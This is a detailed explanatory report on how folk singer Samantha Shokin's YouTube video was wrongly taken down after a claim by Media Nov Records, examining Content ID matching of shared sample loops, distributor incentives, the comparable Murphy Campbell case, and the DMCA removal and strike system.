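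Whether a claim covered the United States depended little on the composition's copyright status there. Among database entries for compositions in the US public domain, 49% of claims covered the United States, compared with 62% for compositions under US copyright. The difference fell to 6 to 9 percentage points when the researchers compared works by the same composer. They suspect that rights holders enter one set of countries for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each work.

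### What the buyer of a sample pack gets

Loopmasters still sells *Folk Legends*, the pack that contained Shokin's voice, for $46.45. It has 634 megabytes of audio, including 16 vocal loops and 12 other vocal samples, along with drums, harps, guitars and oboes. All of it runs at 130 beats per minute, so a producer can combine the parts without adjusting their speed. The page credits the vocals to "semochka", a US-based folk singer who may be Shokin, but it doesn't give the singer's real name. People can also download single sounds through a subscription service, so some may have used the voice without buying the pack.

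Under Loopmasters' *License Agreement*, a buyer can alter the sounds and use them commercially in music that also contains other sounds. The buyer cannot resell them, pass the licence to someone else or use them to develop AI-generated content. Loopmasters or its suppliers still own the sounds. The licence is general and may not cover other labels' packs, but Loopmasters describes "Folk Legends" as its own.

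The agreement also forbids buyers from publishing music that features names associated with the sounds, including those of the artists or the pack. This could help explain why Shokin found her voice in a track without a credit. The rule also makes a sample harder to trace, because a listener who recognises the same voice in two tracks may have no written clue to its source.

Every buyer gets the same permission, so none has exclusive rights in the voice. The agreement does not mention Content ID, but YouTube's rules do not allow a buyer to claim other people's videos because they contain these sounds. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires exclusive rights to everything in a reference file. It excludes non-exclusively licensed material, public domain recordings and compositions, and production loops. Without this rule, the first buyer to register a track could collect the advertising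 money from the videos of everyone else who had paid for the same sample.

A producer can still register a track that contains a shared loop, but has to exclude that part from matching, according to YouTube's *Best practices for references*. Revelator's *YouTube Content ID*, a guide for the distributor's clients, gives the example of a track with 20% shared audio, where the owner can exclude that part and earn money from matches with the other 80%. A track that consists entirely of someone else's non-exclusive sample isn't eligible.

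These rules depend on producers and distributors to say what is in a track, and they receive conflicting advice. The distributor iMusician names Loopmasters in its guidance on royalty-free samples and refuses Content ID for any track that contains non-exclusive samples. But *Royalties and copyright explained*, from another sample seller, Output, advises customers who use only Output's sounds to select "I created all the music myself" when they submit a track for Content ID. Output says its sounds need no separate declaration, although its licence is non-exclusive. A producer who followed that advice could put a shared loop into a reference file in good faith.

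### The same ten seconds in three videos

Suppose two producers, Ana and Boris, buy the pack and use the same ten seconds of Shokin's voice. Ana's track is three minutes long, and her distributor registers it with Content ID without excluding the voice. Boris then uploads his own track. The times below are invented.

| Video | Length | Where the voice occurs | Ana's time minus this video's time | Share of the video that matches |
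|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's track (the reference file) | 180 seconds | 0:30–0:40 | – | – |
| Boris's track | 200 seconds | 1:10–1:20 | −40 seconds | 5% |
| Shokin's original | 50 seconds | 0:12–0:22 | +18 seconds | 20% |

Content ID fingerprints Ana's whole track, including Shokin's singing. When it compares Boris's track with Ana's, the hashes from the voice match and all have the same time difference, so it finds a shared recording. It can match Shokin's video in the same way, even though she published it years before Ana wrote her track, because YouTube compares reference files with every upload, according to its *Qualify for Content ID*. In both cases the software correctly detects that the files share sounds. The mistake is treating Ana's reference file as proof that she owns those sounds.

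Shokin could be in a worse position than Boris because her video is short. YouTube lets rights holders limit automatic claims to videos in which the match reaches a minimum length or percentage. If Ana's distributor set the minimum at 10%, Content ID would claim the original but not Boris's video.

The match with Shokin's video is less certain than with Boris's. If the makers of the pack changed the speed of her singing to fit 130 beats per minute, Ana and Boris would have identical audio, but the original would differ slightly from both. In Wang's method, a change of speed alters the time gaps in the hashes. Content ID can tolerate some alteration, as the audit showed, but whether it found a match would depend on how much the makers had changed her singing.

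If Boris also registers his track, Content ID can detect that the two reference files overlap. YouTube's *Fix reference overlaps* says that whoever supplied the newer file has 30 days to give up the shared part or assert exclusive rights to it. Until they settle this, the claims stay with whoever supplied a file first. That rule would favour Ana, even though neither she nor Boris has exclusive rights to the voice.

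Shokin would have no part in this process without her own reference file, and she might have difficulty using one. YouTube sends matches to manual review if the material is sold or licensed at scale for use in other works, as her recording now is. Even if she owns the copyright, she might be unable to make automatic claims against people who sampled her recording.

Musicians have reported similar problems before. In *Youtube dispute*, posted on a forum for users of Ableton's music software, Sean described making a soundtrack from a Loopmasters kit and receiving a claim over ten seconds of it, because a commercial track had used the same electric piano and guitar loops. Another Loopmasters customer, Rosenfeldt, reported that the distributor TuneCore had flagged new tracks as remixes of somebody else's song, and a reader suggested that shared samples were the likely cause. These are users'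 own accounts, but they describe the same mechanism that Revelator warns its clients about.

Techdirt's *YouTube's $100 Million Upload Filter Failures* (2018) describes an independent artist who tried to earn money from a track built on a licensed instrumental. Content ID then matched the track with other people's videos that legally used the same instrumental. Content ID can also flag an original as a copy. According to Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019), videos of the music game Beat Saber drew claims after the game appeared on *The Tonight Show*, because Content ID treated the programme as the source of the game's music.

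### Does a shared sample explain Media Nov's claim?

A shared sample might explain the claim, but nobody has shown that it does. Media Nov's catalogue would have to include a track containing Shokin's voice, and the company would have to have requested the removal of her video because of a match with that track. The first condition is plausible, since Media Nov's channels carry the kind of music in which her voice had become popular, but no one has publicly identified such a track in the catalogue.

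If software found the match, it may not have been Content ID. In the audit, rights holders chose to take the advertising money in about 95% of claims and blocked the video in 5% or fewer. A Content ID claim can lead to a removal request, but normally only after the uploader disputes the claim and then appeals. Shokin has described no such dispute before her video disappeared. Media Nov might instead have used its own tool, or YouTube's Copyright Match Tool, which finds possible copies and helps rights holders request their removal. A shared sample could mislead either tool in much the same way.

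The company's email to Shokin discussed Koutev's composition and arrangement, which fits somewhat better with a different explanation, that the match was with the song itself. Software might have recognised the melody, or mistaken her performance for another recording of "Bre Petrunko". An employee might also have searched YouTube for the title, without fingerprinting. But Media Nov wrote the email after a journalist had questioned its claim, and may have been looking for a justification.

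Media Nov did not name the work when 404 Media asked. A dance track containing Shokin's voice would have pointed to a shared sample, while a choir recording or an entry for Koutev's arrangement would have pointed to the song itself. YouTube should have the name on file, because a removal request has to identify the work that the video supposedly copied.

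## Media Nov Records and claims made through distributors

The Media Nov Records website gives 1996 as the founding date, 29 years before the company registered in Ireland. 404 Media examined four of the company's YouTube channels and found mass-produced videos with few views, which would earn very little. Removing Shokin's video would have earned the company nothing directly, so advertising money is a poor explanation for this claim.

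### What the Irish register shows

Media Nov Records Limited was registered in Ireland on 10 October 2025, according to Novaknown, which links to a copy of the register entry. Its company number, 799235, is consistent with that date, because Ireland's Companies Registration Office (CRO) issues numbers roughly in order. Business Barometer's *Webnova Limited* (2025) lists number 796995 for a company set up on 9 September 2025, and its *Communications Media Coaching Limited* (2025) lists 799740 for one set up on 22 October. The CRO's *12 November 2025 New Companies Report* (2025) lists numbers around 800930 for companies registered on 5 November.

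The 1996 date could still be true, because a business can trade for decades before its owners set up an Irish company. Media Nov's two shareholders gave addresses in Turkey, so a Turkish predecessor is conceivable. It could not have been running YouTube channels in 1996, because YouTube opened in 2005. Novaknown calls the company's history "invented", but the registration date alone doesn't prove that. Still, a company with a thirty-year history could easily name the earlier business, and neither Novaknown nor TechSpot mentions one.

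An early founding date also makes a claim to Shokin's recording look more plausible than it is, because a company founded in 1996 could have signed the singer or bought the recording when it was new. A company founded in 2025 would have had to acquire the rights later.

Media Nov's registered address is a former church in Dublin, now an office building, where Novaknown counts at least 2,882 other companies. Webnova, which has no known connection with Media Nov, similarly shares its postcode with at least 1,717 companies, according to Business Barometer. Many small firms pay an agent for an address where they can receive official post. The address is therefore little evidence of whether Media Nov is honest, where its staff work, or whether it has staff at all.

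The company had an address in Dublin, owners in Turkey and a phone number in Los Angeles, so Shokin had no obvious office to visit or manager to ask for.

The register also has little information yet about the company's income. A new Irish company does not have to attach accounts to its first annual return, so Media Nov's first accounts are probably not due until 2027. Even then, a small company can leave its income out of the accounts it publishes.

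### The 500 channels

The figure of 500 channels comes from Media Nov itself, and "runs" could mean that it manages the channels for artists or that it owns them. Managing 500 channels would not be especially strange for a distributor, but it would be much stranger for a year-old company to own that many.

404 Media's observations fit the second possibility better. According to Novaknown, each of the four channels held hundreds of videos of looping electronic beats over AI-generated pictures, and the same material appeared repeatedly across channels. Many of the videos had fewer than 100 views. Independent artists would have little reason to post one another's videos.

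Four channels are less than 1% of 500, but they would still be fairly good evidence about the rest if 404 Media picked them at random. If only half of the 500 channels were like this, four random picks would all be like this about 6% of the time. If a reporter instead found one channel and followed links to three others, the four could be an unusual cluster. Novaknown does not explain how 404 Media chose them.

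### How a distributor earns money

Large streaming services generally don't accept tracks directly from individual musicians, who use a distributor instead. Some distributors charge a fee per release or an annual subscription, while others keep a percentage of what the streaming services pay. Many do both, and some sell extras such as copyright enforcement.

The services usually pay from a shared pool. Suppose a service has $1 million to distribute for a month in which people played tracks 250 million times. Each play earns 0.4 cents, so a track with 100 plays earns 40 cents before the distributor takes its share, and 100,000 such tracks would earn $40,000. Because the pool is fixed, that money would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

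A distributor can also register a client's track with Content ID. It then collects the advertising money from matching videos, keeps a percentage and passes on the rest. The claim may appear under the distributor's name even though the distributor owns none of the music. In most cases the distributor relies on the client's assurance that the client owns the track.

Under this arrangement, a false claim that nobody disputes earns the distributor as much as a true one. Checking who owns a recording costs money, and the commission on an obscure track may not cover ten minutes of an employee's time. But YouTube can withdraw Content ID access from a partner that misuses it, which gives distributors a reason to be careful, especially those with a large, honest business to lose.

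A company that sells removals to its clients has a slightly different incentive. It can easily show a client how many videos it has removed, and wrongful removals add to that total just as justified ones do.

Gault notes that much of Media Nov's website is about rights management and copyright protection. On it, the company promises "cutting-edge technology and legal expertise" to secure the royalties its artists deserve. Novaknown and TechSpot don't name any of those artists or give prices, so it is hard to tell whether Media Nov has a real distribution business or mainly handles its own material.

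### What the channels might earn

A rough calculation shows how little money videos like these could earn. If each of the 500 channels has 300 videos with 100 views each, that makes 150,000 videos and 15 million views. The number of channels comes from Media Nov, while the numbers of videos and views are assumptions that roughly fit 404 Media's description. The advertising rates in the table are also assumptions and represent what a channel receives after YouTube takes its share.

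| Assumed payment per 1,000 views | All 500 channels | One channel | One video |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $15,000 | $30 | $0.10 |
| $2 | $30,000 | $60 | $0.20 |
| $5 | $75,000 | $150 | $0.50 |

These are totals since the videos went up, which could cover more than a year. At $2 per 1,000 views, each video earns 20 cents, which pays for one minute of work at $12 an hour. The business could make money only if each video took almost no human time. Generating the pictures with AI and posting the same loops on several channels are obvious ways to save time.

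The channels might not earn even this much, because YouTube does not share advertising money with very small channels. Under a threshold it introduced in 2018, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past year. It can also qualify with 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. A channel in the example has 30,000 views altogether, so to reach 4,000 hours, it would need all of them within one year, at an average of eight minutes each. Three-minute tracks can't reach that average, though hour-long mixes might.

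A company with access to Content ID can get around the threshold by claiming videos that contain its own music and collecting the advertising money, even if the channel that posted them is too small to earn anything. Media Nov advertises Content ID management, so it may be able to do this.

A few videos could also have earned far more than the average. The electronic track in which Shokin first heard her voice has more than 4 million views. At $2 per 1,000 views, it would have earned $8,000, more than a quarter of the total for all 150,000 videos in the example. A company might post huge amounts of music in the hope of a few hits like that, and a sample of four channels could easily miss them.

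Some people make up for a lack of listeners by faking them. In March 2026 Michael Smith, from North Carolina, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. According to Music Business Worldwide, Smith had used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to stream them billions of times. There is no sign of anything similar in the view counts on Media Nov's channels, since someone paying for fake listeners would presumably want more than 100.

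### YouTube's rules on mass-produced music

YouTube allows repetitive, mass-produced videos but does not let them earn advertising money through its partner programme. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and made explicit that the rule covers mass-produced material. A channel that consists largely of such videos can lose all its advertising income. The rule appears to cover the channels 404 Media described.

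In December 2026, YouTube began limiting payouts for AI-generated music, as Flynn (2026) reported on 4 December in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) quotes YouTube as aiming to reduce "the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI" by excluding fully AI-generated tracks.

YouTube's change excludes fully AI-generated music from subscription payments, but does not by itself determine whether a track can earn money in other ways. Music made partly with AI may still qualify if people contributed to it. Several headlines make the change sound broader. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) and *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) both use "demonetize", which suggests the music can no longer earn anything. *YouTube Tightens Subscription-Payout Rules for Fully AI-Generated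 Music* (EconoTimes, 2026) is more precise. The streaming service Tidal had gone further about a week earlier and banned AI music.

The new rule may make little difference to Media Nov. Journalists identified the pictures on its channels as AI-generated but described the music only as repetitive and electronic. The rule would not apply to a repetitive loop made by a person. It also covers only payments, so a company whose music earns nothing can still ask YouTube to remove someone else's video.

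Good figures on the amount of AI music are hard to find. Music Business Worldwide reported in April 2026 that Sony Music had tried to get more than 135,000 deepfakes of its artists' music removed from streaming platforms. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million tracks in a campaign against AI-generated content and streaming manipulation. Both figures count tracks targeted for removal, and Spotify's also includes other abuses, so neither shows how many AI tracks people upload.

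### Why request a removal?

Novaknown points out that a takedown, unlike a Content ID claim, ends a video's advertising income for everyone, including the claimant. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's view that Media Nov makes its claims for money, because a company that wanted the money from Shokin's video should have made a Content ID claim and left the video online.

There was little money to take. At $2 per 1,000 views, the video's 125,000 views would have earned $250 in four years, or about $60 a year, if advertisements ran on it. A company could profit from thousands of such claims only if it spent almost nothing on each.

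Media Nov may have requested a removal because it had no other option. Anyone can fill in YouTube's public removal form, but Content ID is open only to approved companies. Media Nov's advertising implies that it can manage Content ID for its clients, but it might do so through another distributor or have access for only part of its catalogue.

Media Nov could also earn its money from clients. If artists pay the company to protect their music, a removal is part of the service and doesn't need to earn anything itself. The company may also have wanted listeners to find its own version of "Bre Petrunko" instead of Shokin's, although nobody has identified such a version.

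The simplest explanation is that Media Nov sent removal requests in bulk and made this claim by mistake. A company working this way might never consider whether any single request is worthwhile. This would explain why Media Nov said so little about which work it was protecting. It would not explain why the company then wrote of its rights in the music and of legal proceedings, but a company may well prefer to sound as if it has a case when a journalist has just caught it in an error.

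### The Murphy Campbell case

Murphy Campbell, a North Carolina singer-songwriter who performs traditional Appalachian songs, had a similar experience a few months before Shokin. In January 2026 she found songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the singing sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had taken her performances from YouTube, made AI covers of them and released the covers under her name.

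O'Brien (2026), in *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, first published by The Verge, ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors. The results seemed to support the musician's suspicion that the recording was an AI fake. Such detectors make mistakes, but the musician herself was best placed to know whether she had sung the song that way.

A different problem began on 25 March, the day Rolling Stone published an article about the covers. According to Music Business Worldwide, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through Vydia, a distributor owned by the music company gamma. The videos never became public, but the user relied on them to make Content ID claims against several of Campbell's own videos. YouTube told Campbell that she was now sharing the revenue from her recording of "Darling Corey" with the copyright owners of the music in it.

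The songs were in the public domain. One of them, "In the Pines", dates back to at least the 1870s. But Campbell still owned her recordings of them, as Shokin owned hers. If the claims matched Campbell's recordings, the user was collecting money from Campbell's own performances. The timing and the choice of name suggest but do not prove that the user had read about Campbell and chose her deliberately.

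LaManna, Vydia's founder, said the company had released the claims and banned the user. LaManna also said Vydia had nothing to do with the AI covers or with "Timeless IR", a name that had come up in connection with them. LaManna thought the user had probably noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the databases distributors use to recognise music, and had registered them first.

LaManna denied that AI had played any part in the claims, arguing that Content ID requires an exact match, so an AI cover could not have triggered a claim against the original. Content ID can in fact recognise altered recordings and other performances of the same tune, so an AI cover of "Darling Corey" might match Campbell's version. But the user did not need AI, because a copy of Campbell's own recording would have matched better than any imitation, and she had already put the recordings on YouTube,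 where anyone could copy them.

LaManna also defended Vydia's record. Of the more than 6 million claims it had made through Content ID, 0.02%, or about 1,200, had proved invalid, a rate LaManna called "amazing" by industry standards.

Vydia's percentage includes only the errors that somebody found, so it is best read as a minimum. A false claim counts as valid if the uploader never notices it or decides that a few dollars aren't worth an argument. Arnórsson and colleagues found a far higher rate of false claims, but the two rates aren't comparable, because their sample of public domain classical music was much more prone to error than a distributor's ordinary catalogue would be. Campbell's songs are also in the public domain, so her music may carry a similar risk.

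LaManna told The Verge that Vydia had received death threats in the backlash and that people had to leave its offices. Campbell still held Vydia partly responsible but thought the problem went "way deeper" than one distributor.

Later summaries have merged the two incidents. The OECD's *AI-Generated Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, states that the AI songs led to copyright fraud and to takedowns of Campbell's original work. The page states that an AI system wrote the summary. Music Business Worldwide describes the AI covers and the copyright claims as separate, and reports that the claims diverted money from her videos without taking them down.

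| | Samantha Shokin | Murphy Campbell |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | Media Nov Records | A user of Vydia, as "Murphy Rider" |
| Procedure | Removal request | Content ID claims |
| Effect | YouTube took the video down | The claimant received a share of the revenue |
| Basis of the claim | A work that Media Nov has not named | Unpublished videos uploaded through Vydia |
| How it ended | Media Nov withdrew after 404 Media wrote to it | Vydia released the claims and banned the user |
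| Known use of AI | Pictures on the company's channels | Covers on Spotify, in a separate incident |

Campbell's case is a much better example of a claim made for money. The user chose the procedure that pays and supplied files that seem to have had no purpose other than making money. The case also shows that the company named in a claim may not be the one that started it. One of Media Nov's clients could have given it a track containing Shokin's voice, or an old recording of "Bre Petrunko", and Media Nov could have trusted the client. That would be consistent with Media Nov's initial promise to investigate. But Vydia could identify the user responsible, whereas Media Nov has not blamed a client.

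Along with the payout rule, YouTube announced tools to detect AI copies of artists' singing voices. These might find a clone of Campbell's voice on YouTube, though not on Spotify, and they would not help with a false claim based on her real voice.

### The evidence that AI was involved

404 Media saw AI-generated pictures on the Media Nov channels it examined, which is the best-supported fact about AI in Shokin's case. Shokin also thought the company's website seemed "to be entirely AI-generated", but this is an impression and harder to check. Both observations concern how the company makes what it publishes and don't show whether it used AI for its removal requests, which an employee could have filled in.

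The automated takedowns and AI recognition that Media Nov advertises are more relevant because they concern enforcement. If the advertising is accurate, the company could have found Shokin's video and requested its removal with little or no human involvement. But companies exaggerate their technology, and the doubtful founding date on Media Nov's website is a reason to be wary of its other claims. The "AI" might be an ordinary fingerprinting service that Media Nov rents from another company. Novaknown notes that the site does not explain who checks what the AI finds.

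The only expert opinion comes from Alfred Steiner, an artist and copyright lawyer who spoke to 404 Media. Steiner said that, from the outside, Media Nov looked like a little business with too few staff, which relied on various tools, "probably a lot of AI", to find tracks its clients supposedly own and then filed removal requests automatically. Steiner thought it was probably taking down far more than it had a right to, but presented this as a guess. The guess fits what is known about the company's size and advertising, though Steiner doesn't claim to have seen its software or records.

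Like Novaknown, Tróia (2026) presented the use of an automated tool as a fact, writing in *Empresa de IA tenta roubar direitos de música a cantora humana*, for the Portuguese magazine PCGuia, that Media Nov had used AI systems to make the false claim. The phrase "AI content mill" in Gault's headline fairly describes the channels, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI made the claim.

No one has shown what triggered the claim against Shokin. An automated tool is a reasonable first guess, given what Media Nov sells and how poorly the request fitted the video. The guess would be stronger if other musicians reported similar removals by the company, especially many on the same day, because a small staff would have difficulty filing that many by hand. Even then, the tool might not use what most readers think of as AI. A fingerprinting program like Shazam's early one could have found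 Shokin's video and sent YouTube a removal request through a connected form.

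## How a removal request takes a video down

Media Nov had to send YouTube a removal request to take Shokin's video down, regardless of how it found the video. A claimant doesn't have to prove ownership. It makes a few statements, only one of them under penalty of perjury, and YouTube mainly checks that the request is complete and looks valid. US law gives platforms a strong reason to accept most requests. A March 2026 Supreme Court ruling weakened that reason, though probably less for YouTube than for internet providers.

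### What the claimant has to state

Section 512(c)(3) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code lists what a notice must "substantially" include:

1. the signature of someone with authority to act for the owner of the right at issue
2. the copyrighted work that the claimant believes someone has infringed
3. the material to take down, with enough information for the platform to find it
4. contact details for the claimant
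5. a statement that the claimant believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law permits the use
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the claimant has authority to act for the owner.

The threat of perjury applies only to the claimant's statement that it is authorized to act for the copyright owner. A claimant with that authority does not commit perjury by wrongly stating that a video copies the owner's work. If Media Nov had a contract with Koutev's heirs, for example, its sworn statement could have been true even if Shokin sang nothing that Koutev wrote. If the company held no relevant right, the statement was false, but it would be perjury only if the signer knew that. A separate rule makes claimants liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that a video infringes.

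The claimant doesn't have to attach a contract, a registration certificate or a copy of the work. A title could be enough to identify the work, which is a problem with a traditional song, because "Bre Petrunko" could mean the folk song, Koutev's arrangement or any recording of either.

YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* says a person must sign the request with a first and last name, not a company name. The request against Shokin should therefore carry a person's name, even if software filled in the rest. An uploader can ask YouTube for a copy of the request, including that name, the claimant's email address, the description of the work and the claimant's answers to any further questions. Media Nov would not tell 404 Media which work it had in mind, but a copy of the request could show this unless the description is only a title.

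### What YouTube checks

A claimant can submit a removal request through a form on YouTube's website for creators, or send the same information by email, fax or post. YouTube checks that the request contains what the law requires and "appears valid". If something is missing or doubtful, YouTube may ask for a more specific title, evidence that the claimant represents the owner, or confirmation that the claimant has considered exceptions such as fair use. The video can stay up in the meantime.

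In its instructions, YouTube also tells claimants to consider whether the work is in the public domain. This might have stopped a careful person from claiming "Bre Petrunko", but YouTube leaves the judgement to the claimant. In its transparency report for the second half of 2023, YouTube says it is in no position to determine whether a claimant holds the copyright.

YouTube could still have noticed that Shokin uploaded the video years before Media Nov registered as a company, and that the video had the title of a folk song. Neither fact disproves the claim, but either would have been a good reason to ask for evidence of the company's authority. It is unclear whether YouTube asked.

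YouTube rejects some requests. In the second half of 2023, it removed 86.3% of the videos that people reported through its public form. It judged 6.2% of the requests abusive and 6.5% invalid for other reasons, such as missing information or a complaint that was really about a trademark. Almost all the rest involved possible copyright exceptions or unusual cases. Gault is therefore right that YouTube tends to approve claims. It is harder to judge whether it does so automatically, because YouTube says it uses both people and software but doesn't give the share of requests that a person reads.

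### What happens to the video and the channel

When YouTube removes a video, it shows the claimant's name in the video's place and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The claimant can delay the removal by seven days so that the uploader can delete the video first and avoid the strike. Shokin learned of the removal when she found her recording gone, so Media Nov probably chose immediate removal, although she could have missed a warning. A delay would not have helped her much, since she would have had to delete her own recording to avoid the strike.

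A first strike also requires the uploader to complete "Copyright School", a set of four short multiple-choice questions, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*. A strike expires after 90 days, but YouTube's *Tips for copyright removals* adds that strikes don't start to expire until the uploader has completed the course. A musician who ignores the quiz because she has done nothing wrong could therefore keep the strike for much longer.

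If a channel has three active strikes, YouTube may close the account and any associated channels, remove all their videos and forbid the owner to open new channels. Suppose a musician receives strikes for three videos on 1 October, 1 November and 1 December, and completes Copyright School on 1 October. All three strikes are active on 1 December, so she could lose everything she has uploaded. If the third had arrived on 5 January instead, she would have had only two active strikes, because the first would have expired on 30 December.

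Channels in YouTube's partner programme get seven more days to respond after a third strike. They stay online during that week but cannot upload videos, and their strikes stop expiring.

A strike means that YouTube accepted a removal request, not that a court found infringement. Shokin's strike counted the same as one for uploading a stolen film. A claimant can clear a strike early by withdrawing the request, as Media Nov eventually did, and an uploader can try to clear it with a counter-notification. If the strike simply expires, the penalty ends but the video isn't restored.

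### The four tools

YouTube offers copyright owners four tools. The table combines its current descriptions with the access rules in its transparency report.

| Tool | Who may use it | What is automatic | What it can do to a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Any logged-in user | Nothing at first; the claimant can ask YouTube to stop copies of a removed video | Remove it, with a strike |
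| Copyright Match Tool | Members of the partner programme, and anyone who has submitted a valid removal request | Finding possible copies | Nothing until the user acts; the user can then email the uploader or request removal, with a strike |
| Enterprise Copyright Match Tool | Approved users who often need removals and have already submitted many valid requests | Finding possible copies of videos the user has had removed | Remove it, with a strike; the user can select up to 100 videos at once |
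| Content ID | Approved companies with exclusive rights and a need to manage them on a large scale | Finding matches and making claims | Block it, put advertisements on it or track its views, without a strike |

The tool that Media Nov used has not been reported. The company's request could have come through any of the first three, and a company with Content ID can also send a removal request against a video it has claimed. YouTube automatically blocks some short videos between one and three minutes long that have a Content ID claim, whatever the rights holder wanted. Shokin's video lasts 50 seconds, so that rule doesn't explain its disappearance.

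The company's promise of "automated DMCA takedowns" does little to show which method it used. Its own software could find videos and email requests to YouTube without any special access. An employee with access to the enterprise tool could do nearly the same thing by hand. YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool* explains how a user can search public videos by keyword, tick up to 100 results, name one work that they all supposedly infringe and sign once. Someone who searched for "Bre Petrunko" and ticked every result could have removed Shokin's video without listening to it.

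A small number of users can make a very large number of removal requests. According to YouTube, 2,064 users of the enterprise form made about 3.4 million requests in the second half of 2023, or roughly 1,640 each. The 169,424 users of the public webform averaged nine each.

YouTube gives wider access to its copyright tools to people whose earlier removal requests it accepted. This is a sensible way to find experienced users, but a wrongful request that YouTube mistakenly accepts can also count. After a successful removal through the public webform, the claimant can use the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for other copies of the removed video. Media Nov might therefore have received a list of other videos containing Shokin's recording, perhaps including tracks that sampled it. It could then have requested their removal, though nobody has reported that it did.

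Access to Content ID is harder to get because a mistake there can affect more videos. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that supplied public domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. The channel ended up making claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA.

### The 2025 figures

YouTube's transparency report for 2025 shows how small the public webform is beside Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, published in June 2026, summarises the main figures:

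- Content ID generated 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than in 2024.
- 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID, and 4,454 of them used it.
- 295,531 rights holders used the public webform and 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool.
- YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of webform requests to be likely false assertions of ownership, a rate more than ten times that of the other removal tools.

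Active Content ID users thus averaged about 560,000 claims each. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions, which leaves around 13 million removal requests from the other tools. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports just over 3 million webform requests in 2024. If the number was similar in 2025, YouTube caught at least 180,000 webform requests that were likely false.

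The 6% includes only the abuse YouTube detected, so the true rate must be higher unless its reviewers catch every abusive request. In its 2023 report, YouTube defined abusive requests as those its team had "assessed and rejected". It counts a false request that it accepts as a successful removal. YouTube presumably counted Media Nov's request this way, at least until the company withdrew it.

The true rate is higher, but how much higher depends on the share of false requests the reviewers catch, which YouTube doesn't publish and probably can't know. If they catch 62 false requests in every 1,000 requests, and that is four-fifths of the false ones, about 78 in 1,000 are false. If they catch only half, the number is 124. Counting successful counter-notifications wouldn't identify all the false requests they miss, since many uploaders never file one.

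YouTube also treats a request as abuse only if its reviewers conclude that someone used the tools intentionally and maliciously. It describes typical abusers as people who impersonate an owner, hide criticism, attack a competitor or pretend to have made something first. A distributor that carelessly claims a folk song because a client's catalogue contains the same title doesn't clearly belong in any of these groups. If YouTube caught the mistake, it might classify the request as invalid rather than abusive.

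The tenfold difference between the tools also may not reflect the true difference in abuse. In the second half of 2023, YouTube classified as abuse 6.17% of webform requests, 0.96% of those from the Copyright Match Tool and 0.00% of the roughly 3.4 million from the enterprise form. Approved users have more to lose and should be more honest, so some of this difference is surely real. But YouTube may also examine their requests less closely because it has already approved them, in which case it would find less abuse even if the true rates were the same.

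The comparison seems to leave out Content ID claims. YouTube's report distinguishes "claims" from "removal requests", and the 2023 ratio makes sense only without Content ID. The abuse rate was about 0.4% for the Copyright Match Tool and the enterprise form combined, and roughly 16 times that for the webform. Adding a billion Content ID claims would have made that ratio far larger unless YouTube had also found millions of abusive ones. The low rate for the restricted tools therefore doesn't conflict with the high rate of false Content ID claims that Arnórsson and colleagues found for public domain classical music.

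Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, also reported that people were still exploiting the DMCA process in the second half of 2025. Its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes a growing use of AI to abuse such procedures. This makes an automated false claim more plausible in general, but it is not evidence about Media Nov's claim.

### Why YouTube leans towards removal

Under a 1998 US law, a platform that stores uploads can avoid paying damages for its users' infringements if it meets certain conditions, including prompt removal after a proper notice. This protection, called a safe harbour, doesn't require the platform to search its own site for infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, written for the US Congress, calls the arrangement a "grand bargain" between internet companies and the creative industries.

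A platform can ignore a removal notice if it gives up the safe harbour for that video. If the video doesn't infringe, the platform isn't liable for leaving it up, but YouTube would have to be confident that the claimant was wrong. YouTube often describes removal as a legal duty. Its *Strikes FAQ*, for example, says that it removes uploads and issues strikes "to comply with the law".

Ignoring a valid removal request could cost YouTube far more than a video like Shokin's might earn. US copyright law lets a successful claimant seek $750 to $30,000 per work without proving financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose YouTube ignored 100 doubtful requests against videos like Shokin's, and one claimant was right and won $30,000. Before legal fees, that would average $300 per video, about five times what Shokin's might have earned her in a year.

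YouTube risks much less by removing a lawful video. Under section 512(g) of the U.S. Code, a platform that removes material in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the material turns out to be lawful. To keep that protection, it has to tell the uploader promptly and follow the rules on counter-notifications. The uploader therefore bears most of the loss from a wrongful removal.

Careful review would also be expensive. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 13 million removal requests in 2025 would take more than a million hours, or about 600 full-time employees. Google, which owns YouTube, could afford that. But in five minutes an employee could only read a request and listen to a short video. Finding Koutev's score, comparing it with Shokin's singing and tracing who inherited the rights would take longer. At an hour per request, YouTube would need more than 7,000 people.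 Reviewing only suspicious requests this carefully would be much cheaper, but software or a hurried employee would still have to recognise them.

The strike system comes from another condition of the safe harbour. A platform must have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances, and must reasonably carry it out. The statute doesn't define a repeat infringer or mention three strikes or 90 days, so YouTube chose these details. A fixed count is easy to apply and easy to defend in court, but it is crude, because once YouTube accepts an accusation, the accusation counts as an infringement.

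### What *Cox v. Sony* changes

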